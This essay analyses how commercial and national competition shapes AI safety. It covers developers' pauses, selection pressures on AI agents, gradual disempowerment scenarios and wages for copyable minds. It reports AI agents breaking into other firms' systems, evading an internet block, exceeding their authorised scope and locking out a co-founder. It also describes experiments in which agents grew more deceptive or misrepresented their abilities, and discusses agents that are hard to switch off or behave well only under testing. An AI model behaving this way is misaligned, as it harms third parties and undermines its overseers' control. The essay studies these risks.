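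The same month, the *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to check new models, instead of months as before. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release quickly. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true, and a test's length alone doesn't show how many faults it would find. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months in, and faster automated tests may not make up for the lost time. Shorter tests let OpenAI sell a model sooner, while any damage to the company from a fault the testers missed comes later.

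In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), from the news outlet Semafor, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. This policy resembles the leader's behavior in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, where the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

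Anthropic has an explanation besides profit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". He also argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on who builds it and how, and that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first. On that view, a careful developer that stops alone may leave the world less safe. This is Tan's saviour premium. Outsiders would find the explanation hard to test, because a company that cared only about its sales could adopt the same policy and give the same reason. The old pledge would have been expensive only if triggered, so nobody can say how much Anthropic gained by dropping it.

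### Pauses and delays

Later that year, both companies held back planned work. In July, OpenAI found that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar break-ins that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed over the next two months.

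In August, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped most work in which its most capable models use tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced this to an agent that had evaded a block on internet access during training. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

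Whichever account is right, the trigger was the behaviour of the companies' own systems. Competition may have helped to cause the incidents, if hurried staff set up tests badly. Meta blamed a misconfigured test for its break-in, but a company in no hurry could make the same mistake. Even a selfish company with no concern about a global catastrophe could have good reason to pause and fix the problem, because a developer whose agents break into other organisations risks lawsuits, official investigations and the loss of customers. OpenAI lost about two weeks of some training in the August pause, and still began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

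Shelving the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was a larger sacrifice. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope and was due for public release in October. The decision suggests that rivalry left OpenAI some room for caution. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a worse product and customers would notice. OpenAI gave up whatever extra revenue the new model would have earned over the old one, but it hasn't published the figure.

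On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from data. This delay is harder to explain as damage control, because Amodei said that no particular incident prompted it. His stated reason, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, was to hold the company "to a higher standard of safety".

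The delay nevertheless had benefits for Anthropic. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It also began training sensitive models on isolated computers, which protects its property by making the models harder to steal. Amodei announced the delay in an essay calling for laws that would bind every developer, and he presented the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the principles behind those laws. Such laws would mean that Anthropic didn't have to be careful alone. The company could also afford to wait, because it had raised about $81 billion on the stock market 11 days earlier.

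The delay still set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, the delay could use up half its lead. Anthropic was also improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to an estimate made a few weeks earlier by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. At that speed, stopping completely for six weeks would lose as much progress as a twelve-week stop would have a year earlier. UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continued, so the actual loss was smaller.

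Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, WPXI reports. The rise doesn't prove that caution is profitable, since a newly listed company's shares can jump for many reasons, and some buyers may have been betting on rules that would restrain its rivals. Amodei has also claimed that Anthropic often gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but outsiders can't easily check what the company would have earned otherwise.

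He promised to extend the delay if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January. An extension would test the company's restraint more than the first six weeks, because it would reduce whatever lead remained.

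## How competition selects which AI systems and firms survive

When OpenAI and Anthropic delayed their models, people at each company decided to accept the loss. Competition can also work by selection, without changing anyone's mind. On the lake, for example, polluting farms outgrew those with filters.

The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions that together produce natural selection. The members of a population must differ (variation), new members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds must spread faster than others (differential fitness). These conditions don't require genes or intentions, so they can hold for companies, business practices and software as well as animals.

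The speed of selection depends on the relative growth factor, which is one variant's monthly growth factor divided by its rival's. The ratio of their market shares is multiplied by this factor each month, so after *t* months at a relative growth factor of *w*, it equals the starting ratio times *w* to the power *t*.

Suppose a new AI sales agent has 1 percent of a market and an older one has the other 99. If use of the new agent grows 20 percent a month while use of the old one stays flat, *w*, the ratio of their monthly growth factors, is 1.20. The ratio of their shares then rises from 1/99 to 1, an even split, in ln 99 / ln 1.20 months, or about 25. After another 25 months, the new agent has 99 percent. If *w* is 1.02, the new agent needs about 232 months, more than 19 years, to reach half. The timing doesn't depend on total sales, so the new agent would also reach half in 25 months if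 its own use stayed flat and the old agent lost a sixth of its users every month.

A 2 percent advantage could easily vanish within 19 years, because a new invention or law might reverse it. But software can shorten the wait, because an AI company can run more copies of an agent as soon as it has the computers. At a relative growth factor of 2 a month, the new agent would reach half the market in less than seven months. Developers could also revise and replace agents more often. If a factor of 1.02 applied every day, the new agent would get there in 232 days.

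Imitation speeds up the spread further. If *w* is only 1.02 but a tenth of the old agent's remaining users switch each month, the new agent reaches half the market in about six months. A company that switches because it sees a rival's profits is responding to an incentive, but the new practice still displaces the old one. A ruthless practice can therefore take over an industry without driving any company out of business. A firm that refuses to copy it will lose market share, unless investors make up for its slower growth.

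### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known application of this reasoning to AI is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He calls an agent selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

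Hendrycks supports the first premise with Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. He expects many different AI systems because armies, companies and individuals want different things. He also expects new systems to resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs, and some systems to spread faster because users prefer them. Selection could also work quickly because software can go through many generations in the time one human generation takes.

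People could in principle override selection by insisting on safe designs, but Hendrycks thinks competition weakens their resolve. He cites the history of AI as evidence. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Developers have since moved to systems that learn from data, which perform better but are not fully understood by anyone. This is evidence that people give up transparency for performance, but not that AI systems become selfish, so the argument depends heavily on the second premise.

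Hendrycks expects selection to favour usefulness, along with several less welcome traits:

- **Seeming useful.** People keep an agent that tells them what they want to hear, even if another agent would serve them better.
- **Being hard to switch off.** An owner will more readily drop an agent that is easy to remove than one on which the whole business depends.
- **Seeking power.** An agent with more money and influence can achieve more for its owner, who then has more reason to keep it.
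- **Having weak constraints.** An agent whose only rule is not to get caught breaking the law has all the options of a law-abiding agent, plus some illegal ones.

Cooperation also evolves in nature, but Hendrycks doubts that AI systems would extend it to people. Animals return favours while both sides benefit, but people may eventually have little to offer a much more capable AI. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to humans. He also argues that it would not be enough for some developers to build altruistic systems, because others would build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

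Under Lewontin's conditions, some traits will spread, but which ones depends on what makes an AI system grow. Researchers have begun to test this in simulated markets.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Stanford researchers El and Zou trained two AI models that are small by current standards, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models were told to stay truthful as they wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about real news stories.

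El and Zou had a model write two messages for each product, candidate or story. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom chose a favourite. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more like the winner. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. This process selects among messages, since only the winners shape the next version of the model.

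For each task, a larger model, GPT-4o, then checked messages about 1,024 new items for deception and other harms. The table shows results for models that also learned from the audience's reasons. A win rate of 50 percent would mean the training made no difference.

| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
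| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour rose in both models.

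The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training runs. The 14 percent rise, in the first row of the table, amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times and found between 1.8 and 2.5 percent of them deceptive, so a rise that small could be noise. The near-tripling of Qwen's false social media posts is much harder to dismiss.

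The extra deception also cannot explain most of Llama's improvement in sales. Even if every additional deceptive pitch had turned a loss into a win, the win rate would have risen by 0.3 percentage points, not 5.9. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of deception, the model mostly learned to persuade in other ways and became slightly less honest as a by-product.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Training still improved success, and it still increased deceptive sales pitches and populism on average. The average rise in election disinformation disappeared, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. When they showed real people pairs of product descriptions, people preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. The training therefore made the descriptions more appealing to humans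 too, but this test doesn't show whether humans reward lies.

The simulated customers saw only the pitches and couldn't examine a product, return it or warn anyone else. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to punish a fabrication. The results also come from two small models, and a larger model might be better at staying truthful under this pressure or better at deceiving.

### Selection on a trait nobody pays for

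In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) changed only which agents survived, without training the model. They ran markets of 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same difficult arithmetic question. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and didn't know how the market paid them, so they couldn't scheme.

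Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500, so an agent needed to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. The other market had no fines, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An AI model replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose instructions it wrote by revising those of one of the five most profitable survivors.

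| Market | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens per answer in round 1 | Tokens per answer in round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In a market where tokens cost money, an agent that used 309 tokens a round went bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that used 160 lasted until the seventeenth. The survivors had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". Agents that don't write out their working use fewer tokens but make more mistakes, so accuracy collapsed even though the market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy itself. In eight of the ten runs of this market, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder.

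The market without selection, in which agents disappeared at random, helps test whether copying itself was another possible cause. The Price equation, a standard formula in evolutionary theory, divides the change in a trait's average into two parts. One is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is positive when agents with more of the trait spread faster. The other is the average change introduced by copying. Under random removal, only copying and chance affect the average. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent in that market, though with only ten runs the rise isn't statistically significant. If anything, then, copying made agents more accurate, and selection for cheapness had to outweigh that effect.

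This demonstrates selection clearly, but Pilgrim and colleagues set up the conditions for it by using one model and choosing a task in which they already knew that accuracy rises with token use. If checking answers were easy, no buyer would keep paying for ones that are wrong nine times in ten, so the danger is greater in work that buyers rarely check.

Selection can also favour deception directly. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Pilgrim's group had agents bid for contracts and revise their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The group reports that the agents learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. But in single-round bidding before any revision, permission to deceive made agents' bids more deceptive without helping them win. In longer negotiations, one group of strong models won less often with such permission (66 percent of the time) than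 without it (80 percent).

### Can people breed honest AI?

The main objection to Hendrycks is that people decide which AI systems to copy. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, compares AI development to the domestication of animals. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many gentle and obedient breeds, because breeders don't let aggressive dogs reproduce. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks moves from a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, to conclusions that hold only when nobody is choosing. Customers, regulators and developers choose among AI systems, and they can reject the selfish ones.

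OpenAI acted much like a breeder when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authorised scope. But breeders select for whatever traits they want, including aggression in fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich accept that a domesticated AI may be dangerous, for example if an army selects it for lethality. Whether people select for honesty depends largely on whether buyers can detect dishonesty and whether they are harmed by it.

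| | The buyer bears the cost | Other people bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **The buyer can see the trait** | A coding assistant deletes its owner's files. Buyers avoid it. | A sales agent lies to customers. Some companies prefer it. |
| **The buyer can't see the trait** | An assistant hides its mistakes. It spreads until the damage shows. | An agent secretly breaks the law to get results. It spreads because it looks productive. |

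The domestication argument is strongest in the top left cell. Air travel, Boudry and Friederich's favourite example, fits there because passengers suffer in a crash and hear about other airlines' crashes. Hendrycks's argument is strongest in the other three cells. In El and Zou's sales task, a false pitch would have harmed customers, who couldn't check it, and the company selling the product would have profited.

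Laws and marketplace rules can change which AI systems companies want to buy. A company that has to compensate the people its sales agent deceives has a reason to want an honest agent. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) notes a recurring finding that AI agents behave worse when dishonesty is more profitable than honesty, and it proposes that online marketplaces use reputation penalties to make honesty the more profitable choice.

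Developers can also choose to train for honesty. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes a simulated market in which one operator uses many false identities to flood it with fraudulent listings. Larger models didn't behave reliably better than smaller ones. But after training for good market conduct, a model with only 9 billion parameters outscored every other model in the study and still detected false sellers well when most listings were fraudulent. However, the opponents it trained against never adapted, whereas real fraudsters would.

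Developers may miss some traits when they choose which systems to keep. Hendrycks compares AI testing to the emissions tests that Volkswagen's cars passed by running more cleanly in the test than on the road. An AI system could likewise behave well until its developers release it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system must already have selfish motives to hide them, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also expect designers to notice and respond if selfishness builds up over many generations.

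The circularity objection doesn't fully answer Hendrycks. Suppose AI systems vary, for whatever reason, in how much their behavior differs between testing and use. Testing removes those that misbehave during tests and leaves those that misbehave only after release. The systems don't have to plan this, just as the agents in Pilgrim's market didn't plan to save tokens.

The other reply is stronger, and the share-growth rule shows roughly how vigilant designers would have to be. Suppose a dishonest system has a relative growth factor of *w*, and each month developers find and withdraw a fraction *c* of its copies. Its growth factor falls to *w*(1 − *c*), so its share shrinks whenever *c* is above 1 − 1/*w*. Developers need to catch about 2 percent of the copies a month if *w* is 1.02, 17 percent if it is 1.20, and half if it is 2. Imperfect inspection can therefore contain a trait with a small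 advantage, provided the inspectors want to remove it and the systems don't get better at evading them.

All of this assumes that people still control which systems get copied. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral" and copied themselves without permission, those best at surviving and acquiring resources would spread, and they might resist being switched off. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry even considers natural selection a better-established explanation for selfishness than the popular theory that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek to preserve itself because survival helps with almost every goal. Buyers' preference for honesty would no longer affect which systems spread once they were feral, because buyers would not be choosing among them.

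## How rival firms and states could stop depending on people

Companies could legally remove people from their decisions one task at a time, because each step saves money. This could happen even if no AI system ever copies itself without permission.

Suppose an AI agent negotiates a company's contracts and a manager takes 10 hours to approve each one. As the agent gets faster, the company loses more potential work during each 10-hour wait.

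| Time the agent takes | Total with approval | Total without approval | Gain in speed from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 hours | 100 hours | 90 hours | 1.1 times |
| 10 hours | 20 hours | 10 hours | 2 times |
| 1 hour | 11 hours | 1 hour | 11 times |

A company will keep requiring a manager's approval of an AI's work as long as the mistakes the manager catches would cost more than the delay. Better AI weakens the case for keeping the manager because it makes fewer mistakes and makes the delay relatively more expensive.

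The time a company saves by dropping its own review also depends on its trading partners. If managers on both sides review a deal at the same time, the company saves no time while its partner still reviews. If a deal takes 1 hour without review and 11 hours with it, the company's average deal will take 6 hours once half its partners have also stopped reviewing, and 2 hours once nine in ten have. Automation could therefore start slowly and then spread fast, as automated companies come to prefer doing business with one another.

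Trade by AI agents grew 80-fold from a tiny base in three months in late 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter. Agents that shop for people still serve human demand, but the growth suggests that people hand over buying decisions quickly once the software is good enough. The newsletter also relays a company's report that an agent took over the company's group of AI agents and locked a co-founder out of his main means of directing them. A firm that runs through software can lose the ability to intervene without choosing to.

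### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story in which steps like these end in human extinction. Several technology companies sell AI "management assistants". Managers find that the software can run their staff for them, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

In Critch's scenario, the most automated companies, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, soon trade with one another and with robotic factories that can build almost anything. He calls this network the production web. One company in the network develops software that can upgrade the AI management assistants, and within a few years most of the human staff have retired on generous terms.

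People do well at first, because the web of companies sells them goods at very low prices. But the companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and without bank records auditors can't follow what they are doing. Courts offer little help, since antitrust law focuses mostly on harm to consumers. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the web is serving humanity or just keeping it content. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they rely on the web for basic needs and can't shut it down. The web then uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

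In this scenario, managers' consent stops mattering early because companies that wait for it lose business. Human customers matter for longer, but companies need them less as they sell more to one another.

Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes an earlier version of this scenario. A maker of car batteries replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, and an automated investment fund buys its shares. Eventually the company makes batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. In the simplest case, a steel company sells only to a maker of mining robots, which sells only to the steel company, and both grow without serving a person.

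Alexander doubts such a loop would form except by accident. The first companies have to sell to people, their suppliers exist to serve those companies, and every chain of investors ends with a human shareholder. But he worries that small errors could add up along a chain. If each of a hundred companies served 99 percent of the wishes of the one before it, and the errors compounded, the last would serve only 37 percent of the original wishes. Real supply chains correct some of these errors, because a supplier loses its income if it no longer helps make anything people will buy. That correction weakens as people's share of total spending shrinks.

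### Why it wouldn't matter who went first

Critch tells three versions of the story, all with the same ending. Companies automate management first in one version and engineering first in another. In the third, some banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the web of automated companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract these companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax theirs too or lose influence.

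Critch compares this process to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different moments, and anyone who wanders off will usually rejoin, so the group arrives no matter who is leading. He calls such a process "agent-agnostic" because it doesn't depend on which person, company or AI system carries out each step. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains it in terms of roles. To understand the outcome, he would look at whether the market has monopolies, unions and effective regulators before looking at any particular firm.

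Competition keeps the process going because a company that refuses to automate loses customers to one that doesn't. So making one company's AI safe, or shutting that company down, would not be enough. Critch wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well.

Three stories by one author can't show that real economies would behave this way. The process can also continue without any particular participant only while each one has a substitute. A hundred companies can sell management software, but if only two can make the most advanced chips, a refusal by one could change the outcome.

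### Economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument from companies to society. It argues that people could permanently lose influence even if AI improves steadily and no system seizes power. People influence institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions would stop working without them.

| | What it needs from people now | How AI could reduce the need | How that would weaken people elsewhere |
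|---|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | Work and spending | AI does the work, and companies sell more to one another | People have less money to support political causes or the culture they value |
| **Culture** | People who create, choose and pass on ideas | AI produces most of what people read and watch, and keeps them company | People find it harder to organise and easier to accept being replaced |
| **State** | Taxes, soldiers, officials and consent | AI companies pay the taxes, and machines do the work | Laws give less protection to people's incomes and property |

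Today, one social system, such as the state, can often make up for a failure in another, such as the economy. For example, workers who lose their jobs can vote for higher taxes on the companies that replaced them. But this is harder if AI systems shape what voters believe and those companies fund the politicians. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop people from gradually losing influence, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

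In the past, a way of life that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out. This restraint on culture would also disappear once production no longer required people. A critical response, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts this but points out that people would still choose what to watch and read, and would copy those who were visibly flourishing. Those choices protect people best against harms they can see, and only while they have money to spend.

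David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives an example from government. Officials deploy an AI slightly more capable than people and give it muddled instructions, because some want it to pursue world peace and others national interests. Factions keep competing to rewrite the instructions. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure without ever having to disobey anyone, and everyone else permanently loses influence.

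### Why rulers might neglect their citizens

Luke Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* compares a state that relies on AI to one that relies on oil. States that get most of their money from a natural resource often raise ordinary people's living standards less than states with more varied economies do. Economists call this the resource curse, and one explanation is that a ruler who doesn't need to tax citizens gains little by investing in them. Drago and Laine (2025) developed the comparison in a series of essays with the same title.

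Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a citizen's education, which adds $400,000 to her lifetime earnings. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back $120,000, so even a ruler who doesn't care about her has reason to pay. If AI does most jobs and the same education adds only $50,000 to her earnings, the government gets back $15,000, and only a ruler who cared about her or needed her vote would still pay.

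Rulers also need people to fight and keep order. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a general strike can bring down a government. A ruler whose soldiers, police and power-station staff are machines has little to fear from either.

The resource curse isn't inevitable. *When Capital Buys Intelligence* contrasts Equatorial Guinea, where little of the oil money reaches ordinary people, with Norway, where it funds strong public services. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, pay taxes and serve in its army. No country has yet tested whether democracy would last if the state didn't need its people for any of this.

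Rivalry makes it harder for any one state to keep supporting and relying on its people. Suppose a country supports its citizens with a 50 percent tax on AI companies' profits, while its neighbour charges 20 percent. A company that moves next door keeps 60 percent more of its profits and can use the difference to grow. The first country must then cut its tax or lose the companies. Large countries have more room to keep taxes high, because they can tax what companies sell within their borders, and a data centre is hard to move. Military rivalry may allow less choice, since a government that insists on human approval for every order may fear losing to one that doesn't.

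Critch describes a slower version in the discussion of his post. Two countries both want to preserve human values, but a business culture focused only on growth spreads in one of them. That country becomes more productive, and its rival lets a similar culture develop to keep up. No single step is alarming enough to bring the leaders together to negotiate. National feeling may add to the pressure. One commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* observes that many people already want their own nation to win the race to AGI.

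### Would AI warn its owners?

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), replied that Critch's story seems to require AI that fails its owners. An AI aligned with a company's shareholders could automate everything, compete at full speed and still pay them the profits. It would also tell the board where events were heading and help look for a way out. If food or oxygen ran short, AI that served people would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity.

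Critch answered that boards would stop holding regular meetings with their AI chief executives because the meetings slowed their companies down. Every board would wish the others had kept meeting, but none could keep meeting alone without its company falling behind. Each AI would be following its orders to move faster, even as it made more decisions its board disliked. Christiano thought that if an AI drifted from its owner's wishes whenever nobody checked, that was a central example of misalignment.

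If AI stays aligned without supervision, an owner can stop the meetings and keep both her market share and her profits. But if it needs regular correction, competition favours owners who skip that correction, just as it favours those who skip the 10-hour approval.

A warning alone does much less. In the contract example, an owner who responds to a warning by restoring the 10-hour approval completes one deal while her rival completes eleven, so she could fully understand the danger and still ignore it. A warning that all the owners believe might be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need an agreement they can enforce.

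The same problem arises when the harm falls mostly on others. An AI that faithfully served one of the fish farmers would warn him that the lake was dying but still advise him to switch off his filter. The AI might help the farmers negotiate a pact, but somebody would have to enforce it.

Another participant in the discussion thought governments could do that by forcing companies to slow down. Only a few governments would need to act, the participant argued, because the United States, its allies and China then produced about two-fifths of the world's output. Advisers aligned with those governments would warn leaders that they too would die if they didn't act. Critch still saw at least a 10 percent chance that rival cultures would loosen control over their technology until humanity died out.

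*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also argues that there is hope because only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI could advise them. The post estimates that, if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

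Yet the same post raises serious objections to its own view. There might be 20 leading developers in several rival blocs, and hundreds of companies adapting their models. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them, leading developers to stop selling AI that gives unwelcome warnings. Agreements would also be hard to verify. To confirm that a rival's AI would keep a promise, one country's AI might have to inspect that AI's code and training data, and the rival might refuse for fear of spying. Christiano's reply therefore works only if AI can tell its owners the truth and they want to hear it.

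### What ownership and votes could protect

Owners who can't change the course of the competition might still keep the income it produces. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that if people own the machines and AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to people, even when nobody has a job. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among copies might keep those wages low, and governments could tax the wages at more than 50 percent.

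An investor who holds equal stakes in a cautious company and its reckless rival can stay just as rich when the rival takes the cautious company's customers. But her money supports the company she considers dangerous, and a small shareholder has little say in how it behaves. She also misses out if most of the growth happens in private companies whose shares she can't buy.

Duvenaud sees history as a warning to owners. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he notes that the English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. The comparison is imperfect, because aristocrats who kept their money in land didn't own the factories, while a modern investor can buy shares in the companies that replace her. Many aristocrats also stayed comfortable. The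 history suggests that an elite can lose control of a society while keeping much of its property.

Most people own too little to live off their assets anyway. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* concedes that the economic argument points strongly toward concentrated wealth, but finds it more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power to a small elite than of how humanity as a whole could lose it. This could happen through markets, without a coup. For someone outside the elite, it may matter little that a few humans are still in charge.

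The post also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, since people are often selfish and incompetent and aligned AI might govern better. Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026 critics were calling this approach "Handoverism" and accusing Anthropic of planning for it, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had replied at length. Even someone who expects AI to govern well has reason to want a way to take power back, in case the AI turns out to be less aligned than it seemed. Another commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, which accepts correction, would solve the whole problem. Corrigible AI would let people intervene, but competitors might still find it too expensive to use.

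Critics also argue that a gradual loss of power leaves time to respond. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that slightly misaligned AI may not stay that way for long, because millions of AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, would probably either fix the fault or turn out to be sabotaging the work. Sabotage would make this an ordinary AI takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that the gradual scenarios also assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence, but mass unemployment could bring strikes or a hostile government long before companies and armies could manage without people.

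Having more time helps people only if they act while they still have bargaining power. One proposal in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* is to use taxes on AI to give every citizen money that they must invest, letting them spend only the returns. At a 5 percent return, for example, $400,000 in shares would provide $20,000 a year, and the state wouldn't have to approve new funding each year. The scheme would give people a stake in the companies that replaced them, but a later government could still take the shares, and by then it might not need its citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

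## Wages and population when minds can be copied

People may earn little from their work even if they keep their savings and their votes. If an employer can run a copyable mind that does a job as well as a person, the pay for that job depends on how many such minds there are and what each costs to run.

The reasoning goes back to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. If farm workers earn more than their families need to survive, more of their children live to adulthood and compete for work on the same land. Wages then fall until workers earn just enough to stay alive, at which point the population stops growing.

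Industrial societies escaped the Malthusian trap because their output grew faster than their population. A new worker takes about two decades to raise, and as people became richer, many chose to have fewer children. The escape could be temporary. Bostrom (2009) mentions the Hutterites, a religious community whose women have nine children on average, and argues that Malthus would eventually be right if people's living conditions stopped changing.

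In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Robin Hanson argued that copying could restore Malthusian conditions much sooner. He imagined "uploads" (which he later called "ems", short for emulations), computer models of particular human brains that act as the originals would. A copy of a trained adult can start work at once, so the number of workers could grow as fast as factories can build computers and buyers will pay for them.

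### How far the wage would fall

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to find life worth living. She may agree even if the copy has to repay a loan for its own computer. Each new copy lowers lawyers' pay a little, but more copies are worth making until pay falls to the lowest level she would accept. Pay would fall about as far even if most other lawyers refused to copy themselves, because a few willing ones who don't collude are enough to push it down. Their copies could end up doing most of the legal work.

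How many copies this takes depends on how quickly extra workers become less useful. Suppose one more worker initially adds $100,000 a year to output, so employers pay that much, and a copy costs $20,000 a year to run. Suppose also that other capital, such as buildings and machines, stays fixed, and that wages are proportional to the number of workers raised to the power −0.3.

| Size of workforce (start = 1) | Annual wage |
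|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $81,200 |
| 10 | $50,100 |
| 100 | $25,100 |
| 214 | $20,000 |

The workforce must grow by a factor of 5 to the power 1/0.3, or about 214, for the wage to fall to a fifth of its initial level. That is just under eight doublings, which would take about 540 years for a human population growing 1 percent a year and less than eight years for copies that doubled in number every year.

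Total output rises about 43-fold in the process. In the standard model behind this wage curve, owners of capital receive a constant share of output, so their income and the workers' combined wages rise by the same factor. But each copy spends its whole wage on running costs, and that money goes to whoever owns the computers and power stations.

In reality, capital would grow too. The wage in this model depends on capital per worker, so if capital doubles, the workforce has to grow 427-fold to bring the wage down to $20,000. If copies double every year, the wage reaches $20,000 in 7.7 years with fixed capital, 8.3 years if capital grows 5 percent a year, and about 19 years if it grows 50 percent a year. The wage would stay at $100,000 only if capital also doubled every year.

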